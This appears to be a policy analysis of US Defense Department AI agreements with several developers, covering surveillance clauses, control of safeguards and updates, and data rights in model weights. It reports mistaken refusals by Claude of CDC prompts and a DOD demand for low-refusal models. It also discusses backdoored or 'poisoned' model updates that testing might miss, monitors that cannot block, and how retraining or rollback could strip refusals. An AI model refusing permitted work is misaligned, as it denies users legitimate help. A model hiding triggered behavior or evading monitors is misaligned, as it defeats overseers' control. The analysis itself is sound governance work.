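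Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's record and its access to data. He asks whether it would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of DOD run a search for it, and how it would apply to a joint task force that includes intelligence staff. His own example shows a further gap, because Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, is a military command and not an intelligence agency.

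### One case: purchased location data

A military command might buy a file of phone locations covering many Americans from a data broker. Samir Jain, who works with Laperruque at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data, and that using AI to analyze it in large amounts is "not currently restricted by law". The legality of such purchases is in some doubt because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, and no court has decided whether buying the data avoids that requirement. DOD evidently believes it may buy and analyze the data.

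The table lists three things the command might ask a model to do with the file and the most likely result under each set of terms. The Anthropic column relies on press accounts of what the company asked for, because its draft has never been published.

| Request | The ban Anthropic sought | OpenAI's February text | OpenAI's March text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct one named American's movements over a month | Prohibits it if the ban covers any use of bulk data; a ban on "mass" surveillance alone might not | Probably allows it | Prohibits it on any ordinary reading |
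| List everyone who visited a certain mosque on one day | Prohibits it | Probably allows it | Unclear |
| Look for foreign suspects in a file that also covers Americans | Depends on how the draft defined bulk data on Americans | Allows it | Probably allows it |

Anthropic asked for the ban because it would have applied whether or not the analysis was lawful, so DOD could not have answered an objection with a legal opinion. The parties could still have argued over how many Americans a file must include to count as bulk data.

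OpenAI's February text restricts the handling of "private information" and bans "unconstrained monitoring" of it. Data that anyone can buy may not be private, and Axios reported that the wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data open to use. Even if such data is private, the command could argue that its monitoring is constrained, for example by a stated foreign intelligence purpose.

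Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said at the time that the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data on Americans, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. His colleague Katrina Mulligan said that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But an OpenAI spokesperson, describing when such use is legal, told Axios that the military can use publicly available information when it is tied to an authorized national-security mission. If Mulligan is right, the law already forbids the analysis and the contract adds no protection; otherwise, the contract's "all lawful purposes" wording permits it.

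The March text is a real change because it refers directly to commercially acquired data. It also protects individual Americans from deliberate tracking, which a ban on mass surveillance would not. It is less clear whether the text prohibits the mosque search. Carson's imagined government lawyer would argue that "surveillance" means intercepting communications, as it does in FISA, and that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time. On that reading, a single search of data the government already owns would be none of these. Laperruque adds that the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching it later.

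A good answer to this is in the sentence itself, which prohibits tracking or surveillance "through the procurement or use" of purchased data. If analyzing data never counted, the word "use" would add almost nothing, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make words redundant. OpenAI might win with this argument, but it could not be sure of that before cutting off a military customer. Altman acknowledged the problem when asked whether he feared a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal. "Yes, I am," he replied, adding that the company would take on that fight even though it "exposes us to some risk".

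### What the other companies accepted

On May 1, 2026, DOD announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DOD did not specify what it would use the systems for, and Redmond Magazine (2026) noted that the wording gives DOD more flexibility than the terms Anthropic had sought. DOD said it wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. Warren also cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

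More is known about Google's terms than about the others' because The Information reported on them and several outlets repeated its report. The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware reports that it also contains language against using the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It's unclear whether that phrase applies only to the weapons or also to the surveillance. If it applies to both, the terms would allow mass surveillance under human supervision. The word "appropriate" also leaves DOD to judge how much oversight is enough, much like the phrase that Anthropic's lawyers had refused.

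Another clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", which puts in writing the principle DOD had defended against Anthropic. Google could perhaps still object to a use, but it would first have to show that the use was unlawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Axios also reported that the deal is more permissive than OpenAI's, in part because Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google told the Washington Examiner that it remains committed to a consensus against both uses "without appropriate human oversight". More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to make any classified deal.

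xAI had agreed to classified use in February, before the break with Anthropic. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that refer to "certain existing legal authorities" and include agreed safety mechanisms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he called this the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected. None of xAI's actual wording is public. OpenAI's February 27 amendment includes a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely, and The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on xAI or Google. But the outlet was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so a matching section may exist there.

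The public knows little about the terms Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted beyond DOD's phrase and a statement by Fortune (2026) that they are similar to "any lawful purpose". Microsoft and Amazon also supply the cloud systems on which models run, but accepting the standard for their own services does not determine what another developer's license allows. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had agreed to identical language and whether it permits incidental surveillance of Americans. She also asked why DOD had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

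Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, according to TechSpot, and Reflection also represents a push toward open models. Users can inspect and modify open models. If DOD runs one on its own computers, a use restriction would depend almost entirely on the license, because the developer would have no service through which to detect a breach or cut off access.

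## Who controls safeguards and model updates

Control over a running model can matter more than an agreement's wording, because it determines which side has to complain. If a developer's classifier blocks a request, DOD has to seek a remedy under the agreement. If DOD runs the model without the developer's safeguards, the use goes ahead, and the developer has to discover it and bring a claim afterward. A dispute over what "surveillance" means could last for months, and the side that controls the system usually gets its way in the meantime.

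In the two best-documented cases, the developers described very different levels of control over their deployed models. Anthropic told the courts that it could not access its models at all once DOD had deployed them. OpenAI told the public that it would continue to run and update the safeguards around its models.

### What each layer needs in order to work

Refusal training changes the model itself, so every copy retains its effects. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to prioritize targets for drone strikes when The Intercept tried it. Classifiers provide protection only if someone runs them alongside the model and lets them block requests. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, but it helps developers only if they receive the results. Some companies also place staff with security clearances alongside military users. These staff may learn the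 purpose of a request, which software often cannot determine, but they are there with DOD's permission.

A model supplied to the military can lack some of these layers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against DOD, describes this in Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national-security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov instead had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The remaining layers were the model's training and the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

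Refusal training is imprecise, and some of the refusals it produces are plainly mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, but the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence. Standard Claude models may also refuse to handle classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second case before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Reducing both kinds of refusal made the models more useful for legitimate work without changing either of the company's red lines.

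The table shows what a developer can typically reach in three settings. The middle column follows Anthropic's account of its own arrangement.

| | Developer's own cloud | Classified cloud run by another company | Isolated or on-device copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of the model; the developer can replace the model | Part of the model; a new model goes in only after DOD approves it | Part of the model, though DOD may be able to train it away if it holds the model's files |
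| Classifiers | The developer runs and updates them | Anthropic could neither operate nor access them | DOD or its contractor runs them, if anyone does |
| Monitoring | The developer can see use, within whatever limits it has agreed | Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores | The developer sees only what DOD chooses to share |
| Cleared staff | Can observe and advise if DOD admits them | Can work on the system only if DOD gives them access | Can work on the system only if DOD gives them access |
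| Shutting the model off | The developer can do it | Anthropic could not | The developer cannot |

The first two columns both describe clouds, so cloud hosting alone does not give the developer control. It provides a connection through which the developer could run safeguards, but the developer also needs an agreement allowing it to do so.

### OpenAI's claim of full discretion

OpenAI says it has such an agreement. In its account of the February 2026 deal, it retains "full discretion over our safety stack", runs that stack itself and supplies no models with the "guardrails off". It serves the models only through a cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). Cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI contrasted this with other labs that it said had reduced their guardrails and relied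 mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov's weak monitor give that comparison some support, although Anthropic had also kept its safety training.

Some of the safeguards OpenAI described were still plans. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported on March 2 that the red lines rested in part on technical systems the company "plans to build". Sam Altman had earlier written, in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), that OpenAI "will build technical safeguards to ensure our models behave as they should", and that DOD wanted this too. DOD has good reason to want models that behave predictably, but that doesn't show it wanted models that refuse lawful orders.

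The cloud-only rule gives less protection against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device, so a cloud deployment cannot power one. The rule does hinder weapons that must work without a data link, but a weapon that keeps its link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center. A model can also influence a strike without being connected to the weapon. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

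Public information about the cleared staff has a similar gap. The February 27 amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, and assigns them to help government employees set up and use the system. They may well notice misuse, but neither the released pages nor OpenAI's own account mentions any power for them to stop it.

The largest uncertainty is what happens when a safeguard blocks a lawful use. The phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's description of the deal and does not appear in the contract language it published. That language permits any lawful use that also fits "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of these protocols, so DOD is not entitled to answers the stack blocks. DOD could reply that a recently changed classifier is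 not "well-established", or that the protocols are DOD's own. It could also cite "operational requirements" in the same list.

Suppose a military command asks the model to analyze a purchased file of phone locations. DOD's lawyers have approved the request, but OpenAI's classifier blocks it. Under OpenAI's reading of the contract, the system has worked as agreed, while under DOD's, OpenAI is withholding a service it owes. No public information settles which reading is right. The request would stay blocked until OpenAI changed the classifier, so OpenAI would have the advantage at first, but it might have to give in later if DOD won the argument or threatened to leave.

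Hegseth's January memo suggests that DOD thinks lawful use should prevail. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings on request, which resolves the same conflict in DOD's favor.

The fully redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment could cover who controls safeguards and model updates. The title could refer to OpenAI's oversight of how DOD uses the system or to DOD's oversight of the system. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept obtained have no such section, but they also omit the classified-network agreements, so the section's absence is weak evidence that OpenAI won terms its rivals did not.

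### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A released version of modification P00003, which The Intercept reported on in September 2026, suggests that DOD wanted to control refusals by specifying them in advance. OpenAI's deliverables included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". They were meant for "national security problem sets", which the document did not describe.

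Because the phrase appears in a list of deliverables, it makes a low refusal rate a performance requirement. A model that often refused would fall short of what DOD had ordered, and OpenAI could be in breach because a safeguard was working as intended. Such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with full discretion over the safety stack.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards" on the model. A milder reading is that DOD wanted to avoid mistaken refusals like the one the CDC ran into. The wording fits both readings because it doesn't set a number or distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. OpenAI could also have put a permissive model behind a strict classifier. All the protection would then depend on OpenAI continuing to run the classifier, and moving a copy of the model to another system would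 leave the classifier behind.

Both parties deny that the phrase is in their contract, but OpenAI's denial is broader. OpenAI says that DOD proposed such language and that the company "has never agreed" to it, while DOD says only that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. If the phrase was in force in the February 6 version until a later amendment removed it, DOD's statement would be true but OpenAI's would be false.

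The way the document came out also gives some reason for doubt. The Intercept had asked for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released pages carries a draft label. The government lawyer who had confirmed it as the signed version took that back after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and later promised to send the "correct document", with no definite date. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He offered to explain how DOD had come to release the wrong file, and then stopped replying. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in an unrelated copyright case.)

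No corrected document appears to have come out since. On September 13, the TechRadar article *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) still described the language as disputed. Even a corrected P00003 would leave the current terms unknown, because the February 27 amendment has the same "Mission Models" heading but all the text under it is redacted.

OpenAI says it had DOD's request for minimal refusals removed from the deliverables. That is more likely than not true, since a false claim would be easy to expose if the signed text came out. But OpenAI also confirms that DOD made the request. Other developers can expect the same one, and a developer that wants to keep its safeguards would need to have it removed from the deliverables too.

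### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The dispute over Anthropic's technical access began with a four-page memo that Emil Michael, DOD's lead negotiator, wrote on March 2, 2026, to justify designating the company a supply-chain risk. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt DOD had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

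Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its head of public sector and its chief science officer. According to Anthropic, once it hands over a model, it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and cannot log in, see prompts or push changes. A deployed model is static, so it does not learn or degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. DOD and the cloud providers test every new model before use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with the model's baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

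The government's position then changed, according to the district court. In a declaration of March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the final arguments, government lawyers said that real-time access was not DOD's "true concern" and that the threat was a "poisoned" new version of the model. The court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. In the Washington case, however, Michael filed a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery and mentioned the company's cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only DOD could give those engineers access and that they would work under DOD's supervision.

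The worry about updates is more serious than the worry about a kill switch. Testers learn how a model responds to the prompts they try, so they could miss a behavior that only a rare input triggers. At a hearing in Washington on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* recounts that the judges also pressed both sides on whether the "black box" nature of the models could justify the designation. Roger Parloff of the legal publication Lawfare noted that this case was still pending when the California court heard final arguments in the other case.

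The California court answered that DOD decides when to install a new model, that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that existing tests would find a planted flaw, and that many other defense suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. These are good reasons to think Anthropic was no more dangerous than its competitors, but weaker reasons to believe testing would catch a well-hidden change, since only Anthropic had submitted evidence on that point.

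Michael also had a complaint that did not depend on technology. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that DOD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies seeking any role in operational decisions and says it proposed contract language giving up any veto. If Michael's account is accurate, the company was asking for an approval step it could not enforce, since DOD could have gone ahead without calling. But a commander who intended to honor the agreement would still have had to wait for an answer. A developer could avoid this objection by settling exceptions in writing before deployment.

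The facts that helped Anthropic in court also show that it could neither have seen DOD cross a red line nor stopped it from doing so. Michael's original fear of a vendor that can change a system during an operation better fits the arrangement OpenAI describes, in which the company runs and updates classifiers on a live military system. DOD accepted that arrangement within hours of breaking with Anthropic. The unpublished terms may restrict OpenAI more than its public account suggests, or DOD may have trusted OpenAI more. The court found that "trust" was the only factor specific to Anthropic on which the government still relied. If OpenAI's discretion also rests on trust, the company could lose that discretion in the next disagreement.

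### Terms for updates

Developers need to update their systems to fix faults and block new ways of getting around safeguards. But an update can also change how a tool behaves after a military unit has tested it, so an agreement has to say who decides when updates take effect.

A commercial contract gives the developer most of the control over safeguards and model updates. The version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that GSA approved on April 30, 2026, lets the company update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI has to email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on 30 days' written notice. The clause sets no deadline for the email, so it could arrive after the change. Customers have no right to test an update first, refuse it or go back to the earlier version. The right to leave does not cover features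 that OpenAI provides "on a beta or evaluation basis", which would describe much of what DOD buys under a prototype agreement.

These terms are workable for office software, where a customer can tolerate a week of problems. A right to cancel in 30 days would be of little use to a military unit that relies on a model during an operation.

Under the same agreement, customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which clearly favors the developer. But if the documents conflict, the order form prevails over everything else, and OpenAI's policies come last. An order form that promised all lawful uses could therefore override both the usage policy and the rule against bypassing safeguards. A developer that wants its safety stack to prevail should say so in the highest-ranking document. OpenAI also has to keep performing and comply with the contracting officer's decisions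 during a formal dispute, so the government could try to have a block lifted before the dispute is resolved.

The parties to an OT agreement can write something better suited to military use. They have five main options, which they can combine:

- Advance notice is the easiest to agree on. It gives units time to prepare and leaves the developer free to make the change. DOD still cannot refuse an update it dislikes, and a fixed notice period delays urgent repairs.
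- Acceptance testing lets DOD try each new version on its own tasks before using it. DOD already did this with Claude, and Anthropic listed acceptance criteria among the narrower measures that could have replaced the designation. Testing also gives a developer some defense against a charge of sabotage. It takes time, however, which is awkward when Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The criteria need care as well, because a test that counts every refusal as a failure would push the developer to remove its safeguards.
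- A version freeze keeps the model unchanged for a set period or for the length of an operation. Commanders get a tool whose behavior they know. They also keep its known faults, and a frozen model can become less reliable as the material it works on changes.
- Rollback allows DOD to return to the previous version if an update causes trouble. It costs little if someone has kept the old copy. The developer would want to exclude versions with serious known flaws, or DOD could use rollback to escape a new safeguard.
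- An emergency patch lets the developer act at once when someone is exploiting a flaw. DOD has the most to fear from this option, since a developer could call an objectionable mission an emergency. The agreement can reduce that risk by defining an emergency as a technical fault or an attack, whatever the purpose of the mission.

OpenAI's commercial agreement has a partial model for the last of these. OpenAI may suspend service without notice to stop a "Security Emergency", but must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and restore access promptly.

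The best combination may differ between the model and the software around it. Training a replacement model takes long enough for DOD to test the result, so a freeze followed by acceptance testing is a reasonable rule. A developer can change a classifier much faster and may need to do so the same day. For classifiers, the parties could allow emergency patches and give DOD a quick way to reverse any patch that blocks work unrelated to the fault. Anthropic had no way to deliver a patch to a deployed system. A developer in that position would also need DOD or the cloud operator to promise to install patches by a certain time, because the right to make them would otherwise be worth little.

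## Who holds the data, the adapted model and the usage records

A developer that wins control of a model's safeguards can still lose it through the license. If the Department of Defense (DOD) receives a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) and the right to change them, it can remove the model's refusals or hire another company to do so. Data-rights terms also determine whether the developer may read the military's prompts and train its other models on military data. Engineers and program managers have to help lawyers with these terms, according to *Intellectual Property Cadre*, the web page of DOD's intellectual property specialists.

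### How funding decides the standard rights

In a standard contract, the company usually keeps ownership of what it develops, and the government receives a license. The scope of that license generally depends on who paid for the development, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a review of DOD's data rights in five weapon systems. The standard categories are:

- Unlimited rights cover work that the government alone paid for. DOD may use it, change it and give it to anyone for any purpose.
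- Government purpose rights cover software that the company and the government paid for together. Under the DFARS, DOD may let outsiders use and modify the software, but only for the government's purposes. The company keeps the commercial market to itself for five years, or for another period that the parties negotiate, and then DOD's rights become unlimited.
- Restricted rights cover software that the company developed entirely with its own money. Limited rights are the equivalent for technical data, such as engineering drawings. Both mostly keep the material inside the government.
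- Specifically negotiated license rights are whatever the two sides agree on instead, although DOD may not accept less than limited rights in technical data.
- A commercial license gives DOD the rights that the vendor's other customers ordinarily get.

A large AI model fits these categories badly. The 2002 definition of restricted rights in the Code of Federal Regulations lets the government use a program "with one computer at one time". A large model runs on many processors and serves many people at once, so a company would have to grant broader rights before DOD could use the model normally. But restricted rights also allow the government to modify its copy of a program, which for a model could include retraining.

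It is unclear whether weights count as software. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) includes programs, algorithms and formulae, excludes databases, and does not mention weights. A file of billions of numbers that a program reads could be classed as either software or a database.

The answer matters because datasets get less protection than software. According to Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, DOD can push for wider rights in a commercial dataset if the company modifies it while performing the contract. DOD has also taken a very broad view of which data it needs for "operation, maintenance, installation, or training", a group in which it receives unlimited rights. ("Training" here means teaching people to use equipment, not training models.)

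The funding test applies to each part of the software that the parties can separate, so DOD's rights in an adapted model can depend on how the developer adapts it. If the developer puts the military training into a small add-on file (an adapter), DOD might get unlimited rights in the adapter and only restricted rights in the base model. If the training changes the base weights throughout, nobody can separate the part that DOD paid for. The whole adapted model would then probably count as jointly funded, and DOD could let a competitor of the developer work on it.

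### What DOD advises for OTs

Each of these categories applies to an OT only if the parties write it into the agreement. The Department of Defense's OT guide recommends an "outcome-focused strategy", in which officials describe what users want to achieve over the system's whole life, then list the data and software the company must deliver and the rights DOD needs in each.

The 2018 edition advised the government to "balance the relative investments and risks" of the two sides, as The Government Contractor noted in an article on negotiating these terms. This resembles the standard funding test, but in an OT either side can use it only as an argument. A developer can point out that it paid for the base model. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *DIB Adoption of AI for Defense Applications*, defense manufacturers likewise ask DOD to recognize the investment that training a model requires.

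Some of the guide's other advice could cause a developer to lose its safeguards. It tells officials to assess, before awarding production work, how limits on their rights would affect the cost of later upgrades and the chance of getting competing bids. Refusing to hand over an adapted model may therefore count against a developer when DOD decides on production.

The guide also suggests that if the company has a right to terminate, the agreement should say what the company owes DOD when it terminates. That may include software created during the project and a license to use it. A company that terminated because DOD had crossed its red lines could therefore have to deliver the adapted model. To prevent this, the company would need to exclude the model's weights from those obligations.

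DOD's manual on contractor data, updated in November 2025, covers OTs as well as standard contracts, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*. The manual gives officials procedures for ordering, inspecting and accepting data, but they still have to negotiate the rights.

### One adapted model under three agreements

The table uses a hypothetical case in which a developer trains its existing model further on military intelligence reports and DOD pays for the extra training. The last column shows only one of many bargains the parties could reach.

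| | Commercial license | Standard development contract | Negotiated OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer keeps them and DOD uses the model as a service | The developer owns them; DOD has restricted rights in any copy it receives | The developer keeps them; a third party holds a copy in case the developer goes out of business |
| Adapted weights | The developer keeps them and runs them for DOD | Probably government purpose rights, so DOD may hire another company to retrain them | DOD may use and test them; the developer has to approve any retraining |
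| Training data from DOD | DOD's; the license says whether the developer may reuse it | DOD's; the developer uses it only for the contract | DOD's; the developer deletes its copy when the work ends |
| Test sets | Each side keeps its own | DOD has unlimited rights in tests it paid for | DOD keeps some tests secret and shares the results |
| Prompts and outputs | DOD's; the developer processes them to run the service | DOD's; the developer sees them only if the contract says so | DOD's; cleared staff from the developer may read a sample |
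| Monitoring logs | The developer's, because it runs the service | DOD's if it runs the system | DOD keeps them for a fixed period and sends the developer a summary |

The commercial license protects the weights best. OpenAI's terms for government customers of the reseller Carahsoft, for instance, forbid reverse engineering and "model extraction", which means copying a model by studying its answers. The terms also limit OpenAI, because a material change to its policies binds the customer only if the law requires the change or the customer agrees to it, which the customer can do by using a new service. OpenAI therefore cannot add a use restriction during the contract just by editing its website.

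The rights in the middle column are of little use to DOD unless the contract also requires the developer to deliver the weights, because DOD needs a copy of the software to use a license to change it. A developer that fails to limit DOD to narrow rights can still protect the model by keeping the weights off the list of deliverables.

Secrecy rules can matter more than ownership. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a model trained on classified reports will probably have to stay on classified systems, whoever owns it. The developer could own the adapted weights and still need DOD's permission to inspect them.

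Test sets also need protection, because a high score no longer shows that a model can handle new tasks if the developer trained it on the test questions. DOD could then accept a model that is less reliable than it appears.

### DOD's 2025 guidance on AI

In August 2025 the Department of Defense (DOD) published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a supplement to its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). The supplement lists a dozen aims an AI program might have. DOD may want to keep a system running without depending on its maker, retrain the model on new data, let other companies modify it, or transfer it to other platforms and to allies. It may also want to share telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. The list also includes using commercially available technology and protecting what companies have developed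 privately.

These aims are hard to combine because an AI company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights secret, while much of the list assumes that DOD can open up the model and change it. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's 2026 article for lawyers who advise AI companies, warns that developers may refuse such a license or charge a large premium for it, and some may decide not to bid.

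Trope also objects that the supplement mentions retraining nine times in 15 pages but doesn't specify who will do it. It could be DOD, the developer or one of the developer's competitors. Trope imagines a model built for aerial reconnaissance that DOD later retrains to identify targets and justify launching a missile from a drone, even though the contract banned that use. DOD might be unable to discuss such plans beforehand, because they would be classified and few newer contractors have the necessary clearances.

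According to the supplement, weights and related data determine the ability to "maintain and retrain models" and to "modify the model's behavior". Trope infers that DOD is less interested in repairing models than in changing what they will do. This short list is weak evidence for that, because maintenance comes first and any repair to a model modifies its behavior. But a license that permits every change to a model's behavior lets DOD remove the model's refusals, whatever DOD's reason for wanting the license.

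Trope considers the supplement coherent in itself and blames DOD's later conduct for turning it into a "conflicted" strategy. The supplement tells officials to explain why they need particular rights and to describe the intended uses. Within five months, DOD was openly disagreeing with Anthropic, and it later threatened the company instead of using the ordinary remedies for a contract dispute. The dispute was about permitted uses, while the supplement is mainly about rights to change and share systems. Still, a developer that has watched DOD try to remove one negotiated limit has reason to be careful about handing over weights, which it could not take back.

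### What DOD learned from maintaining weapons

DOD wants independence because of its long experience with equipment it could not repair by itself. This dependence on one supplier is usually called vendor lock. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) describes avoiding it as the ultimate objective of DOD's traditional licensing negotiations, and proposes a different framework for AI. GAO found vendor lock in all five programs it reviewed in 2025: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker combat vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine.

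The Army tried and failed to buy unlimited rights for the basic Stryker. In 2024 it gave the prime contractor a five-year support contract without competition, for about $534 million. F/A-18 maintainers spent more than a decade trying to obtain the rights to certain radio-frequency cables and have resorted to taking them from grounded aircraft. When a crane motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, the repair contractor would not fix it without the original manufacturer present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks.

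DOD also had trouble with data it had already bought. F/A-18 officials rejected 80 percent of data deliveries because the contractor had put improper restrictive markings on them. Reviewers check a 5 percent sample and return the whole delivery if they find any error, so the share of faulty documents could be lower than 80 percent.

GAO chose these programs partly because they had known problems with data rights, so the sample cannot show how common vendor lock is. An earlier DOD survey of more than 200 programs suggests it is widespread. Half of those that responded had gaps in their data or rights that hindered competition or government-run maintenance, and most had been unable to resolve such problems. Nearly half said the price they were quoted for the missing data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

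The cost argument applies only partly to AI models. DOD keeps a combat vehicle for decades and cannot replace the whole fleet just because one part is unavailable. It can switch to another company's model much more easily, and by May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. It could still become dependent on a model that a unit has adapted heavily. But if DOD keeps the training data and the test sets, it can repeat the adaptation on a competitor's model. It would have to pay for the training again, but it would not need the first developer's weights.

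The F-35 program is the closest parallel to a developer-hosted model. Program staff have to use the contractor's systems to see current technical data, because the copies they receive are often out of date. A military unit that uses a hosted model is more vulnerable to a lost connection, because it could not use the model at all without one.

F/A-18 officials reached a compromise on technical data when they bought the last aircraft. DOD may share some of the data freely. For more sensitive data, the manufacturer has the first right to do certain work, and DOD may give the data to another company if the manufacturer declines. A small number of officials may view 20 further specifications when they need to. An AI agreement could similarly let DOD share test results freely, give the developer the first right to retrain the adapted model, and tightly limit access to the base weights.

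Such an arrangement would protect the developer's business better than it would protect the developer's safeguards. If DOD asked for a model with fewer refusals and the developer declined, DOD could take the adapted model to a competitor. The developer would also need a term requiring anyone who retrains the model to preserve specified refusals.

Competition can push companies to offer wider data rights. When the Army bought a new weapon system for the Stryker, it gave higher ratings to bidders that offered wider rights, and it obtained a complete technical package. DOD could score AI developers the same way. A company that keeps its weights secret for safety reasons would then lose points to one that already publishes its weights and gives up little by offering wide rights.

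GAO made three recommendations, including better guidance for programs that did not buy the rights they needed at the start. DOD agreed with all three, but GAO still listed them as open as of September 2026. DOD expects to publish an updated guidebook in July 2027.

### Access to usage records

A developer cannot enforce a use restriction if it never learns how the military uses the model. The evidence is in the prompts, the outputs and the logs of who used the system and when. The standard data-rights categories do little to help a developer get these records, because they mainly define what the government may do with a company's material.

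DOD has good reasons to keep these records to itself. Prompts can reveal targets, plans and gaps in intelligence, and a foreign government could steal any extra copy. A developer that trained on the records might also put military secrets into a product it sells to the public. But a developer that sees no records cannot correct mistaken refusals unless DOD reports them.

An agreement can let a developer inspect records for misuse but forbid it to train on them. It can also limit how much the developer sees. DOD might send only a monthly count of blocked requests, which would show a sudden change in use but not whether a particular mission crossed a red line. Cleared staff who read a sample of prompts would be more likely to notice such a violation, though a small sample could miss it.

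If DOD refuses to share any records, the developer can ask it to keep the logs for a fixed period and to let an inspector general or another cleared reviewer examine them after a complaint. The developer could not detect a breach on its own, but if a news report or a whistleblower led it to suspect one, the evidence would still exist. Without a duty to keep records, DOD could delete them under its ordinary retention rules before anyone asked to see them.

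The agreement should also specify who else may receive the records. Sharing telemetry with partners outside the government is a possible aim under the August 2025 supplement, so a competitor could receive usage data that the developer is not allowed to see.

### What the companies tell DOD about their own models

In 2025, all four companies agreed to brief DOD under an "information sharing" provision, which covers a different kind of information. The Intercept reported that the companies also comment on DOD's plans for adopting AI and that some briefings take place in classified settings. Google also agreed to brief DOD on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

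In return, DOD may give developers "appropriate briefings" on missions. These can help a developer anticipate how the military will use its model, but DOD decides which briefings are appropriate, and a mission briefing is not a record of what the model did. The Intercept's account mentions no right for the companies to see prompts or logs, though one could exist in the redacted parts.

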